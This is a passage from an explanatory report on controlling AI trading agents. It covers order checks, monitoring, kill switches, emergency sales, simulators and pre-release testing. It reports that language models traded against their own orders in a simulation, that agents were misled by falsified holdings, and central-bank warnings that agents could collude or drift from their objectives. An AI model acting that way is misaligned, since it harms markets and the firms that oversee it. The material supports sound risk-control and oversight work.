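Checks can also block trades that would have done no harm. *TradeGauntlet* measured this effect in 1,680 simulated sessions with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes, and the model could send orders once a minute. In some sessions it had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In others it acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time while keeping its position within 30 lots.

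The researchers compared sessions with and without a gate, their term for a set of order checks. The full gate had four main rules:

- No order could exceed twice the "reference depth", the typical quantity that other traders offered at the best prices.
- The agent's open orders on each side could not exceed twice that depth in total.
- The agent could have open orders at no more than two prices on each side.
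- No order could trade against another of the agent's own orders.

The last rule targeted the only misconduct the simulator detected in these sessions. The table gives the results for market making. "Two-sided fills" are the number of lots the agent bought or the number it sold, whichever is smaller.

| Model and prompt | Sessions with self-trades, no gate | Two-sided fills, no gate | Two-sided fills, full gate |
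|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with a reminder about conduct | 2 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with a reminder about conduct | 1 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The gate eliminated self-trades. Across both prompts, it reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by an average of 3.2 lots, or about 15%, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 4.3 lots. Most of the reduction probably came from the rule on the number of prices, because Sonnet tended to quote at several prices at once. That rule accounted for 63 of Sonnet's 89 rejections, compared with 16 for the rule against self-trades and 9 for the cap on total open orders. These counts don't show how many fills each rule prevented, though, and the researchers didn't test Sonnet with the total cap alone.

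The reminder, a single sentence in the prompt, prevented most of Sonnet's self-trades with no detectable loss of fills, but self-trades still occurred in two sessions. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the reminder reduced its fills by 2.8 lots with no detectable benefit. So an instruction can reduce fills by more or less than a block does, depending on the model, but only the block prevented every self-trade.

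In the buying task, neither model traded with itself. Sonnet bought nearly all of its 40 lots with or without the gate. Haiku bought about 60%, and the cap on total open orders lowered that share by 5 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 10).

Every session had a worst-case position limit, including those labelled "no gate", so the experiment doesn't measure that limit's cost. A rule about the number of prices, which doesn't limit exposure directly, caused seven times as many rejections as the cap on the total size of open orders. This suggests that developers should measure each rule's cost separately.

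### Checks backed by mathematical proof

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a check that lets an order through only if software can prove that the order follows the rules. The design, called the Lean-Agent Protocol, uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof.

Before trading starts, a compliance officer writes a rule in English, and an AI model called Aristotle translates it into Lean. If the code doesn't compile, Aristotle tries again. The system stores the finished rules. During trading, a gateway intercepts each order and combines its details with figures such as the available capital to form a mathematical statement that the order satisfies the rules. If Lean's kernel verifies the statement, the order goes to the market. Otherwise the gateway blocks it and records the reason.

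Rashie expects each check to take about 5 microseconds. That figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access a computer system, so it doesn't show how quickly the gateway would handle a trading order.

The main weakness is the translation from English. One of the paper's example rules is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." This sentence has at least three reasonable meanings. The table shows how much a firm with $1 million could spend under each if it made up to ten trades of the largest size allowed.

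| Meaning given to the rule | Total spending allowed |
|---|---|
| Each trade is at most 10% of the capital available at the start of the day | $1,000,000 |
| Each trade is at most 10% of the capital not yet spent | About $651,000 |
| All the day's trades together are at most 10% of the starting capital | $100,000 |

All three versions can be valid Lean code. The compiler finds logical errors, but it can't check which version the compliance officer meant. If Aristotle outputs the first and the officer meant the third, the kernel will apply the rule as written and approve ten times as much trading as the officer intended.

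Rashie identifies the translation as the system's main vulnerability, mostly because an attacker could manipulate it. The translation can also go wrong by accident if two officers use different words for the same quantity. To prevent this, Rashie proposes a fixed table that links each financial term to one symbol in the code. Rashie also proposes a trial period in which the system only observes, while people compare its verdicts with their own. The translation's error rate is unknown until someone runs such a trial.

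The paper argues that a language model used as a filter would fail the US rule's "exclusive control" test because it might occasionally let a bad order through. But that test concerns who controls the check, and the rule requires controls to be reasonably designed, not infallible. A mathematical proof would not by itself meet the rule's other requirements, such as the annual review.

For a simple comparison, such as whether 950 is below 1,000, ordinary code gives the same answer as a proof. Proofs are more useful for showing that a check works in every possible sequence of events. Amazon, for example, used Lean to prove that a rule forbidding an action in Cedar always overrides a rule permitting it. A developer could likewise prove that, under the open-order rule, no sequence of orders, fills and cancellations takes the position past its limit.

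Even then, the proof would apply only to the numbers the check receives. If a fill report were lost, the kernel would approve the same extra purchase as an ordinary check, and the account would still exceed its limit.

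## Monitoring, halting and closing positions

An order check runs only when an order arrives, but a lost fill report or a price fall can take an account past its limits at any time. Monitoring software therefore recalculates positions and risks between orders. It can alert a person, restrict the agent or stop it. If it stops the agent, someone must decide what to do with the agent's open positions.

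### Comparing records during the day

Reconciliation during the day has to allow for fills that the broker has recorded but the agent has not yet recorded. The agent's open orders show how large the resulting difference between the two records can be.

Suppose the agent's record shows 1,750 shares and an open order to buy 150. If the broker reports 1,900, the fill report may still be on its way, so the software can wait a few seconds before it raises an alarm. If the broker reports 2,050, that order can't explain the difference, and the software should raise the alarm at once. A fast agent can do a lot of damage during the wait, so it should send no new orders in that stock until the records agree. An agent that trades every five minutes loses almost nothing by pausing for a few seconds.

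Article 17 of the European Commission's RTS 6 legally requires firms that trade with algorithms to compare their own logs with the open orders and exposures that their exchanges, brokers and clearing firms report, in real time if they report in real time. The daily comparison that Ren and colleagues describe would not satisfy this rule at a broker that reports fills immediately. Firms must also be able to calculate their own exposure, and that of each trader and client, in real time. For derivatives, they must have limits on long and short positions and on the overall position of each strategy.

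### Alerts for exposure, losses and stale prices

A monitor that recalculates leverage with every new price can detect a passive breach, and an alert set below the limit gives some warning. The example account starts with leverage of 1.9 and a limit of 2. An alert at 1.95 goes off after a price fall of 2.8%, and the account breaches the limit after a fall of 5.3%.

Loss alerts catch faults that leave exposure small. Suppose a faulty agent keeps buying 500 shares and selling them for 2 cents less per share. Each round trip costs $10. At ten orders a second, or five round trips, the agent loses $50 a second and reaches a $5,000 loss in 100 seconds, without ever holding more than 500 shares.

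Both alerts are useless if the price is out of date. The simplest safeguard is to measure the age of the latest price, but an old price may only mean that a quiet stock hasn't traded for several minutes. Many data feeds send a regular "heartbeat" message to show that the connection works even when nothing trades. The monitor can also compare the price with a second source. When Interactive Brokers' software rejected negative oil prices, its last accepted price must have grown older while the market was busy, so an age check would probably have raised an alarm.

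Article 16 of RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor it in real time whenever it is sending orders. The risk team must not report to the trader. The software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", which could take much longer. At Citigroup in 2022, about 14 minutes passed before the trader cancelled the mistaken orders. Even in five seconds, an agent trading at the example account's limits on order size and order rate could buy 25,000 shares.

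These duties apply to investment firms. A private person who runs an agent through a retail broker has to set up similar alerts or rely on the broker's.

### How a detector scores an unfamiliar market

Qin and colleagues' crypto futures trading system, FineFT, has one autoencoder for each type of market. It detects unfamiliar markets by measuring how badly these autoencoders reconstruct recent market data.

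The raw error is hard to interpret, so the software turns it into a rank. After training, it stores each autoencoder's error on every market state that the autoencoder learned from. (The error includes a small term that keeps the compressed data in a standard form.) During trading, a new state's score is the share of stored errors that are at least as large as its own. A score of 0.01 means that only 1% of the training states fitted as badly or worse.

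A single odd reading should not stop the agent, so the software smooths the scores over a recent window:

new total = γ × old total + latest score.

Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly old scores fade. The software keeps a total for each type of market and compares the highest one with a threshold. If the highest total is below it, no autoencoder fits the market, and the detector switches to FineFT's cautious rule, which opens no new positions.

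Suppose γ is 0.8, the threshold is 1 and the best-fitting autoencoder usually scores 0.5. Its total settles at 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 2.5. The market then changes and every score drops to 0.02. The next five totals are 2.02, 1.64, 1.33, 1.08 and 0.89, so the detector fires on the fifth reading. The study's data has one reading every five minutes, so the delay is 25 minutes. By comparison, the Swiss franc rose 11% in two minutes in January 2015.

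A smaller γ would shorten the delay, but the detector would also fire more often on harmless readings. Qin and colleagues chose γ, the threshold and the window length by testing them on six months of data between the training and test periods. Those settings suit a future market only if its odd readings resemble the ones in those six months.

### Nearly 1,000 false alarms a year

A rank score produces some false alarms by construction. Without smoothing, a threshold of 0.01 flags about 1% of the states in an autoencoder's training data. The rate is likely to be higher on new data from the same kind of market, because autoencoders usually reconstruct their training data better than new data.

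A monitor that runs every minute and is wrong 1% of the time gives 3.9 false alarms in a 390-minute US stock session, or about 983 in a year of 252 trading days. If there are ten real problems a year and the monitor catches them all, only about 1% of its alarms are real. Staff soon learn to ignore such alarms, as Knight's staff ignored their 97 emails. Crypto markets never close, so there the same monitor gives about 14 false alarms a day for each agent, or 1,440 for a fleet of 100.

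Cutting the error rate to 0.1% leaves about 98 false alarms a year, and roughly one alarm in eleven is then real. Another option is to keep the original error rate but wait for three bad readings in a row, which delays real alarms by two minutes. If the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in ten years. But errors tend to cluster, because a feed that is late this minute will probably be late the next. If each false reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the three-reading rule still leaves about 630 minutes of false alarm a year.

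Readers can't calculate FineFT's false-alarm rate from its published results, because nobody labelled which market states were really dangerous. The cautious rule was in control for most of the bitcoin test, which could mean the market had changed or the threshold was too strict. The study's main example of a successful warning is a single case from July 2023.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the example account sells its $190,000 of stock at every alarm and then buys it back, at a cost of 0.05% each way, each false alarm costs $190. At that rate, 983 false alarms cost about $187,000, nearly twice the account's equity. Blocking new purchases for a few minutes costs far less.

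### Responses short of a full stop

A designer can match the response to how reliable the alarm is and how much damage a delay would do. The table gives one possible arrangement.

| Alarm | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Market looks unfamiliar | Halve the size of new positions | Some lost profit |
| Leverage above 1.95, a stale price, or records that differ | No new positions; allow only trades that reduce existing ones | Missed trades |
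| A limit breached, or the same order sent repeatedly | Block the agent and cancel its open orders | Nobody manages the positions until a person takes over |

Article 17 allows this kind of scale. When a post-trade control goes off, the firm must take appropriate action, which may mean adjusting the algorithm, shutting it down or withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

Halving the size of new positions does not reduce the ones the agent already holds. If the market is already dangerous, reducing existing positions is safer, but this can go wrong when the agent's and broker's records differ. Suppose the agent's record shows 1,900 shares and the broker's shows 1,750. An order to sell 1,900 looks like a reduction, but it would leave the account short by 150 shares if the broker is right. The software should allow a sale of no more than the smaller figure.

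If the agent stops buying at leverage of 1.95 and resumes as soon as leverage falls to 1.94, it may switch back and forth all day. Resuming only below 1.85 prevents most of this switching. After a full stop, a person should find the cause before the agent restarts, because a fault that caused one breach will probably cause another.

### What a kill switch leaves open

A kill switch stops an agent's new orders and cancels its open ones. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, including client orders, at any or all exchanges. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) calls this ability essential for managing risk. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can stop one agent without stopping the rest.

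The gateway should block the agent before cancelling its orders, because an agent that is still active may replace them if it is short of its target. After sending the cancellations, the gateway should wait for the exchange to confirm them. Some orders may fill before the cancellations arrive, so the position is certain only after the confirmations and another reconciliation.

Cancelling all orders can also remove protection. If the agent has stop orders waiting at the exchange, the switch deletes them too, leaving the position exposed with no agent to manage it. Article 12 refers to "any or all" orders, so a firm can design its switch to keep the stops. But a stop left in place needs monitoring, because if somebody sells the shares by hand and the stop then triggers, it could open a short position.

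Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders and doesn't require the firm to close the position. The regulation doesn't define the "orderly withdrawal" in Articles 16 and 17 or set a deadline for it. Article 14 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions. The firm therefore has to decide how quickly to sell.

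### The cost of selling quickly

Suppose a kill switch has stopped an agent that holds 200,000 shares worth $100 each, or $20 million. Other traders normally trade 20,000 of these shares a minute. Assume that selling lowers the average sale price by

1% × √(shares sold ÷ shares normally traded in the same time).

Selling everything over ten minutes lowers the average price by 1%. Selling everything in one minute means selling ten times the normal volume, which lowers the average price by 1% × √10, or about 3.2%.

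Selling more slowly saves money on price impact but leaves the shares exposed to the market for longer. The table's figures are calculated assuming a steady pace of sale and normally distributed daily returns with a standard deviation of 2%. The third column shows the market loss that the firm has a 1% chance of exceeding.

| Time taken to sell | Loss from price impact | Market loss in a bad case | Total |
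|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $632,000 | $27,000 | $659,000 |
| 10 minutes | $200,000 | $86,000 | $286,000 |
| 30 minutes | $115,000 | $149,000 | $264,000 |
| 100 minutes | $63,000 | $272,000 | $335,000 |
| 390 minutes (a full session) | $32,000 | $538,000 | $570,000 |
| No sale for a full session | $0 | $932,000 | $932,000 |

Selling over about half an hour has the lowest total cost of these choices. Selling at once costs more than twice as much, and leaving the position alone costs more than three times as much in the bad case.

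Faster selling becomes more attractive when the market is volatile. If the standard deviation triples to 6%, the total for a 30-minute sale rises to about $562,000, while the total for a ten-minute sale is about $459,000. However, buyers tend to withdraw in volatile markets. The price-impact formula assumes normal volume, so it would then underestimate costs, especially for the fastest sales.

The firm's own limits can rule out the cheapest choice. With a limit of 5,000 shares per order, the sale needs at least 40 orders, which is only an inconvenience. A cap of 10% of normal volume is more serious. It allows only 2,000 shares a minute, and a 30-minute sale would need more than three times that rate. Keeping to the cap stretches the sale to 100 minutes, which adds $71,000 to the bad-case total in the example.

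The RTS 6 procedure for overriding a block applies to one trade at a time, and a firm is unlikely to manage it 40 times in half an hour. The firm can avoid this problem by setting a separate, higher cap in advance for orders that reduce a position after an emergency stop.

This choice matters little for a small account in a heavily traded stock. By the same formula, selling the example account's 1,900 shares in one minute would cost about 0.3%, or $590. It does matter for small accounts that hold something with few buyers, such as the Lobstar Wilde token.

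### Drawdown halts

A drawdown halt stops the agent, and usually sells its positions, once the account has fallen by a set percentage from its peak. Suppose the example account is at a peak of $100,000, holds $190,000 of stock and has a 5% halt. A price fall of about 2.6% triggers the halt, and the software sells everything. If the stock recovers by the evening, the account still has $95,000, while an account without a halt is back at $100,000.

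After the halt, an account that holds only cash stays 5% below its peak, so the agent would never trade again if it had to wait for the drawdown to shrink. To restart it, the owner has to raise the limit or measure drawdown from a new starting value, which allows another 5% loss. If the owner reset the starting value after each halt, the account would be down almost 19% by the fourth.

These objections are weaker than they look. After a halt, the account misses any recovery, but it also misses any further fall. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, the halt costs nothing on average apart from trading costs and the stock's usual long-run return. Selling would have hurt in some real cases and helped in others. Selling during the brief drop in the SK Hynix contract would have made the loss from a two-minute error permanent. But selling euros at 1.08 francs, two minutes after the Swiss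 central bank dropped its exchange-rate floor, would have beaten holding them, because the rate settled at around 1.05.

The better argument for halts is that a large loss may be a sign that the agent is faulty or that its policy no longer works. Suppose a faulty agent would lose another 30% of the account, while a sound one would recover the 5% it has lost. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5 ÷ (5 + 30), or one in seven.

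Whether that chance is high enough depends on how easily ordinary price moves trigger the halt, which depends as much on the size of the positions as on the loss at which the halt is set. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, a stock falls by 2.6% or more on about one day in 25. At leverage of 1.9, ordinary price moves could therefore trigger a 5% halt up to ten times a year, and the chance for an agent with one fault a year would be well below the one-in-seven mark. At leverage of 0.5, only a price fall of 10% or more triggers the same halt, and a fall that large in one day is rare enough to justify stopping, whatever the cause.

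A gradual rule reduces positions as the drawdown grows. For example, the account can hold stock worth ten times the amount by which its value exceeds $95,000. At $100,000 it holds $50,000 of stock. If the price falls 5%, the account drops to $97,500 and the rule cuts the stock to $25,000. The account then stays above $95,000 unless the price falls by more than 10% before the agent can adjust. This rule also locks in losses because it sells after the price falls. If the price recovers fully before the rule buys any stock back, the account ends at about $98,800.

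### When many agents stop together

A firm normally plans its emergency sale as if it were the only seller. If ten firms each hold 200,000 of the same shares and their agents all sell over the same 30 minutes, they sell 2 million shares in total. Under the same price-impact assumption, the average price falls by 1.8%, compared with 0.6% if one firm sold alone, and each firm loses $365,000 instead of $115,000. The lower price may then trigger drawdown halts at other firms, even though every agent has followed its own limits.

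The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI's risks to financial stability over the past two years. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, discussed how AI models could threaten that stability. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank was simulating herding, in which many traders make the same move at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

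In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond in similar ways to the same trigger. She said this was especially a concern if their objectives drift from the original ones. Trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, she noted, but that could change quickly.

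Breeden described experiments with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work could also explore remedies, such as building public policy goals into agents' objectives, or a safeguard like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised the safeguard as a question to study and did not propose a rule.

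In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee's assessment that month found that such effects could arise even if each system worked as intended. The committee judged that agents still had a limited role in the most important financial functions, and asked for safeguards to increase as agents gain authority.

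An October survey by the Bank and the FCA, which Business Quarter also describes, supports the view that full autonomy is rare. Among the financial firms that answered the full survey, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so these figures don't show how many of the agents trade.

### The case against market-wide halts

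Exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. In the US, a 7% daily fall in the S&P 500 pauses trading in all stocks for 15 minutes, unless the fall happens near the close. A halt designed for AI agents would have to improve on this.

It is hard to decide what should trigger a halt. Breeden's example was a meltdown caused by faulty models, but people may not know the cause in the first few minutes. A trigger based on prices works without a known cause, but it also stops trading when prices have good reason to fall. A pause would have helped with the false SK Hynix price, which people could have corrected in minutes. It would only have delayed the euro's fall against the franc, because the central bank had removed its floor on the exchange rate.

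Traders who know what will trigger a halt can make it more likely, because they have a reason to sell before they are locked in. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% move in its main index and an early close after a 7% move. It closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it. Many observers blamed the rush to sell ahead of the threshold, though prices might have fallen that week anyway. Trading agents could make such a rush worse, because they can continuously track how close the market is to the threshold and sell within milliseconds.

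Halting only the AI agents would let people keep trading, but it requires a reliable way to identify the agents' orders. The halt would also remove agents that are buying. Many liquidity providers withdrew during the October 2025 crypto crash, and a halt on agents could force a similar withdrawal.

A trading halt leaves every position open, just as a kill switch does. Firms can't hedge or reduce their exposure on the closed market, but lenders may still demand collateral and related contracts may still trade elsewhere. An agent blocked from selling a stock might sell an index future or a crypto contract that tracks the same price, which moves the selling to a market with fewer buyers. To prevent this, a halt would need to cover several exchanges and countries at once, and crypto exchanges that trade around the clock would be the hardest to include.

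Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch in September 2026, as Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. The term can mean switching off a single model or halting a market. Switching off a model that many firms share would stop similar agents together without closing the market to everyone else, but it would also leave all those firms with unmanaged positions at once.

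## Testing for rare conditions before release

Emergency stops and forced sales are expensive, so firms try to find an agent's faults before it trades at full size. Testing the agent over a few hundred ordinary days reveals little about how it will behave in conditions that arise once in several years.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of breaching a limit every day, and the days are independent. The probability of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

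(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The table applies this bound to a year of 252 trading days.

| Clean days | Upper bound on the daily breach rate | Breach days a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63 (one quarter) | 4.8% | 12 |
| 252 (one year) | 1.2% | 3 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2,520 (ten years) | 0.12% | 0.3 |
| 7,560 (30 years) | 0.04% | 0.1 |

After 500 days of testing without a breach, an agent could still breach its risk limits about 1.5 times a year. A developer who wants to show that breaches happen at most once in ten years needs about 30 years of testing without one.

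The evidence is even weaker in real markets, because neighbouring days resemble each other. If calm and turbulent periods last about 50 days each, 500 days contain only ten separate periods. An agent that fails in one kind of period, which makes up 26% of the total, would still have a 5% chance of meeting none in the test. Running 100 copies of the agent for five days doesn't help, because all 500 results come from the same five market days.

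Developers also tend to test many versions and keep the best. A version that breaches a limit on 0.5% of days has an 8% chance of going 500 days without a breach. If a developer tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will show no breaches.

A clean record also applies only to the version that produced it. ESMA (2026) lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider retesting. An agent retrained every quarter never has more than 63 trading days of evidence behind its current version. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If five updates each add 0.04 to an agent's usual leverage, taking it from 1.7 to 1.9, the price fall needed to breach a limit of 2 shrinks from 17.6% to 5.3%. Comparing each version only with the previous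 one would miss this.

### Ways to test more conditions

Developers can add rare conditions to a test instead of waiting for them. Each method finds some kinds of breach and misses others.

| Method | Breaches it can reveal | Breaches it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past crises | Excess leverage or drawdown at prices that really occurred | Those caused by the agent's own effect on prices, or by events without precedent |
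| Scenarios written by people | Those caused by events that someone can imagine but that have never happened | Those whose cause nobody thought of |
| Generated market data | Those that need an unusual sequence of price moves | Those caused by shocks larger than the generator produces |
| Simulators in which other traders react | Those caused by the agent's own orders or by many agents selling together | Those that depend on the exact size of the reaction |
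| Deliberate faults | Those caused by wrong records, failed checks or missing stops | Bad trades by a policy whose records are correct |

A replay uses recorded prices, which don't react to the agent's orders, so it would show none of the $632,000 in price impact from the earlier example of a one-minute emergency sale. A language model's training data may also include accounts of the March 2020 crisis, so a good result in a replay of it may not carry over to a new crash.

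Published tests often leave out details that a reader needs to judge them. In their survey *Agentic Trading*, Xia and colleagues examined 80 systems that had traded in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. They found a reported chronological split between training and test data for only 50 of the systems, reported transaction costs for 47, and an explanation of how orders were executed for 47.

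Testers can write scenarios that are missing from the historical data, such as the end of a currency floor. They can also start from a breach and work backwards. The example account breaches its leverage limit after a 5.3% price fall, so the tester lists events that could cause a fall of that size.

A test scenario has to include trading conditions as well as prices. If the stop order in the earlier Swiss franc example is assumed to fill at its trigger price, the test will show a loss of 1,000 francs, when the loss could be as much as 35,000.

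### How closely simulated markets match real ones

Generated data can provide thousands of years of trading, which makes the 3/n bound very small. But the bound applies only to the simulated market, which may be calmer than the real one.

Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, tested a basic simulator that draws each new order from probabilities estimated on two years of real data. They ran it for the equivalent of 1,000 trading hours in Pfizer shares and compared the results with the real market. The simulator matched the mix of orders, the average volatility and most five-minute price changes, but it produced too few large moves. An agent could therefore pass a very long test in this simulator without encountering a crash.

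Simulators can produce extreme price moves. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) describes one whose returns have an excess kurtosis of 29.5. Excess kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur and is zero for a normal distribution. But a simulated market with realistic price moves may still react unrealistically to the agent's orders.

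Noble and colleagues added such a reaction to their simulator. After a run of purchases, sales by other traders become more likely, which pushes the price partly back down. They then tested a strategy with different position limits. A larger limit always earned more without the reaction, but when it was included, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain limit. A developer who used the simulator without the reaction to choose a position limit would have set it too high.

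*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five neural networks that simulate a market one order message at a time and were trained only to predict the next message. It inserted a series of 100 small buy or sell orders and measured how far the price moved. It repeated each run with the inserted orders hidden from the network to separate the network's reaction from the mechanical effect of the orders.

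In real markets, the price change is roughly proportional to the order's share of daily volume raised to the power 0.5, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. The table shows the range across the five networks for each stock. The last column compares the size of the impact with its typical size in real markets.

| Stock | Exponent (about 0.5 in real markets) | Impact as a multiple of the real value |
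|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 4–17 |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 6–18 |
| Google | 0.73–1.21 | 3–25 |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 15–38 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 24–99 |

Electronic Arts, the only one of these stocks missing from the training data, had the most exaggerated impact. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) proposes passing a simulator only if its exponent is between 0.3 and 0.7. By that standard, 3 of the 25 combinations of network and stock would pass.

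The simulated prices also failed to recover after a large order as real prices do. A real price typically reverses about a third of its move within one or two times the length of the order. On AMD, four of the five networks left the price beyond its level at the end of the order, and the researchers attributed the fifth network's apparent recovery to a general drift in its prices. In such a market, an agent that sells stock to reduce its leverage could push the price down so far that its leverage rises. The test would then report a breach that would probably not happen in reality.

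Models that more closely resembled real data did not consistently produce more realistic price impact. For Google stock, the models closer to real order flow tended to have more realistic impact exponents, but for Microsoft they tended to have less realistic ones. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested only one month of data and one rate of trading, so other conditions could give different figures. For now, these simulators can show that an agent's sales might set off further selling, but not how large a sale it would take.

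### Deliberate faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. The tester connects the agent to a simulated exchange that records the agent's true position, then interferes with the messages between them.

For example, testers can delete one fill report and see within one trading cycle whether the order check relies on the agent's own record, as it did in the earlier case of the missing 150 shares.

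Waiting for the same fault to occur naturally could take years. If one fill report in 100,000 goes missing and the agent is due 100 a day, it will miss one about every four years. A 500-day test then has a 61% chance of including no missing reports.

| Fault | How the tester causes it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed price | Freeze the price feed while the simulated market keeps moving | Open no new positions until a fresh price arrives |
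| Lost fill | Delete one fill report | Reject the repeat order, using the exchange's record |
| Restart | Stop the agent while it has open orders, and erase its current conversation | Read positions and open orders from the broker before trading |
| Missing stop | Reject the stop order after the purchase has filled | Resend the stop or close the position |
| Mixed software versions | Leave one server on the old version, as happened at Knight | Refuse to start until all versions match |

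Two faults that are harmless separately can cause a breach together. Ten faults make 45 pairs, and testing each pair in five market scenarios takes 225 runs. Ordinary code that always responds the same way needs only one run per test. A language model may respond differently each time, so the 3/n bound applies again, and 30 clean runs of a test show only that the model's failure rate in that test is probably below 10%. Repeating all 225 tests 30 times takes 6,750 runs. The smaller number of runs is a practical reason to enforce limits in ordinary code.

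*TradeTrap* in effect ran a test of this kind by showing two agents false holdings, and both failed. But it tampered with only one type of record and had no separate order check to test. Nobody seems to have published a broad comparison of how trading agents and their controls handle accidental faults.

Testers should also trigger the controls. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists checking that hard blocks work as an example of effective practice. It also recommends reviewing the software that reverses temporary increases in credit limits. If an owner raises a position limit from 2,000 shares to 5,000 for one afternoon and the software never lowers it again, even a working order check will continue to allow positions of up to 5,000 shares.

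### Staged release

Even a good simulated exchange differs from a real one, so firms usually release an agent in stages. The first stage is paper trading, in which the agent receives live prices but trades with simulated money. This can reveal a broken data feed or a bad restart without risking any capital, but it can't show how real orders would fill. Noble and colleagues found that about a quarter of events in their order data came too soon after the previous one to be a reaction to it. Many of these events probably came from rival traders racing to act on the same signal. A paper-trading system that assumes every order arrives ahead of its rivals will miss cases where one half of a hedge doesn't fill.

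In the second stage, firms trade small positions with real money. The FCA found that firms sent small pilot trades to the market and examined them closely. Many firms also gave an established algorithm the same review as a new one before using it in a new market.

After that, the firm can raise the limits as evidence accumulates. One simple rule is to hold constant the product of the upper bound on the breach rate and the largest loss a breach could cause. After 63 days without a breach, the bound is 4.8%, so a possible loss of $1,000 gives a product of $48 a day. After 252 days without a breach, the bound is 1.2%, and the possible loss can rise to $4,000. The permitted loss grows in proportion to the number of days without a breach.

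The rule assumes that the agent behaves the same way at every size, which is only partly true. Price impact grows roughly with the square root of order size, so an order 100 times as large moves the price about ten times as far. A small trial may also never reach the exchange's size cap or use up the available buyers. Each increase in size therefore needs its own period of close monitoring, and a breach or a material change should return the agent to an earlier stage.

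### Testing duties in RTS 6

Articles 5 to 10 of the European Commission's RTS 6 set out what investment firms in the EU must do before and after they release an algorithm. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU.

| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 5: General method | Set out methods for development and testing; have a designated person authorize each release or substantial update; record who made and who approved each material change |
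| 6: Conformance testing | Check that the algorithm works correctly with the exchange's or broker's system and processes its data properly |
| 7: Test environment | Keep testing for unintended behaviour and market stress separate from live trading; remain responsible even if a vendor provides the environment |
| 8: Controlled deployment | Before release, set limits on the number of instruments and exchanges, on order prices, values and numbers, and on positions |
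| 9: Self-assessment | Review systems, governance and compliance every year; the risk team writes a report, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a team, and senior management approves it |
| 10: Stress testing | Every year, test systems and controls at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months |

Article 5 requires methods that "ensure" an algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended way. No realistic number of test days can prove this, so a firm has to combine testing with the limits in Article 8. The European Commission writes in the regulation's preamble that these limits should be cautious and that firms should monitor a new algorithm more intensively. The articles don't specify how much evidence a firm needs before it raises the limits.

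The two volume tests in Article 10 mostly measure capacity. A system can process twice its usual peak and still calculate every position wrongly. Doubling the peak of the previous six months may also be too little if those months were calm. When the Swiss franc's floor ended, for example, the number of euro–franc forward trades briefly rose to nearly 60 times its previous level.

### What supervisors found

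The firms in the FCA's 2025 review all traded with their own money. Most carried out the required conformance tests, and some ran many more than the exchange asked for. The quality of simulation testing varied much more. The better firms tested against stressful periods from the past and quickly added new ones as they occurred.

Some of the other firms tested their algorithms but had no formal written procedures. Firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' simulations. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the regulator used attestations with two firms. An attestation is a formal assurance that a firm will make the required improvements.

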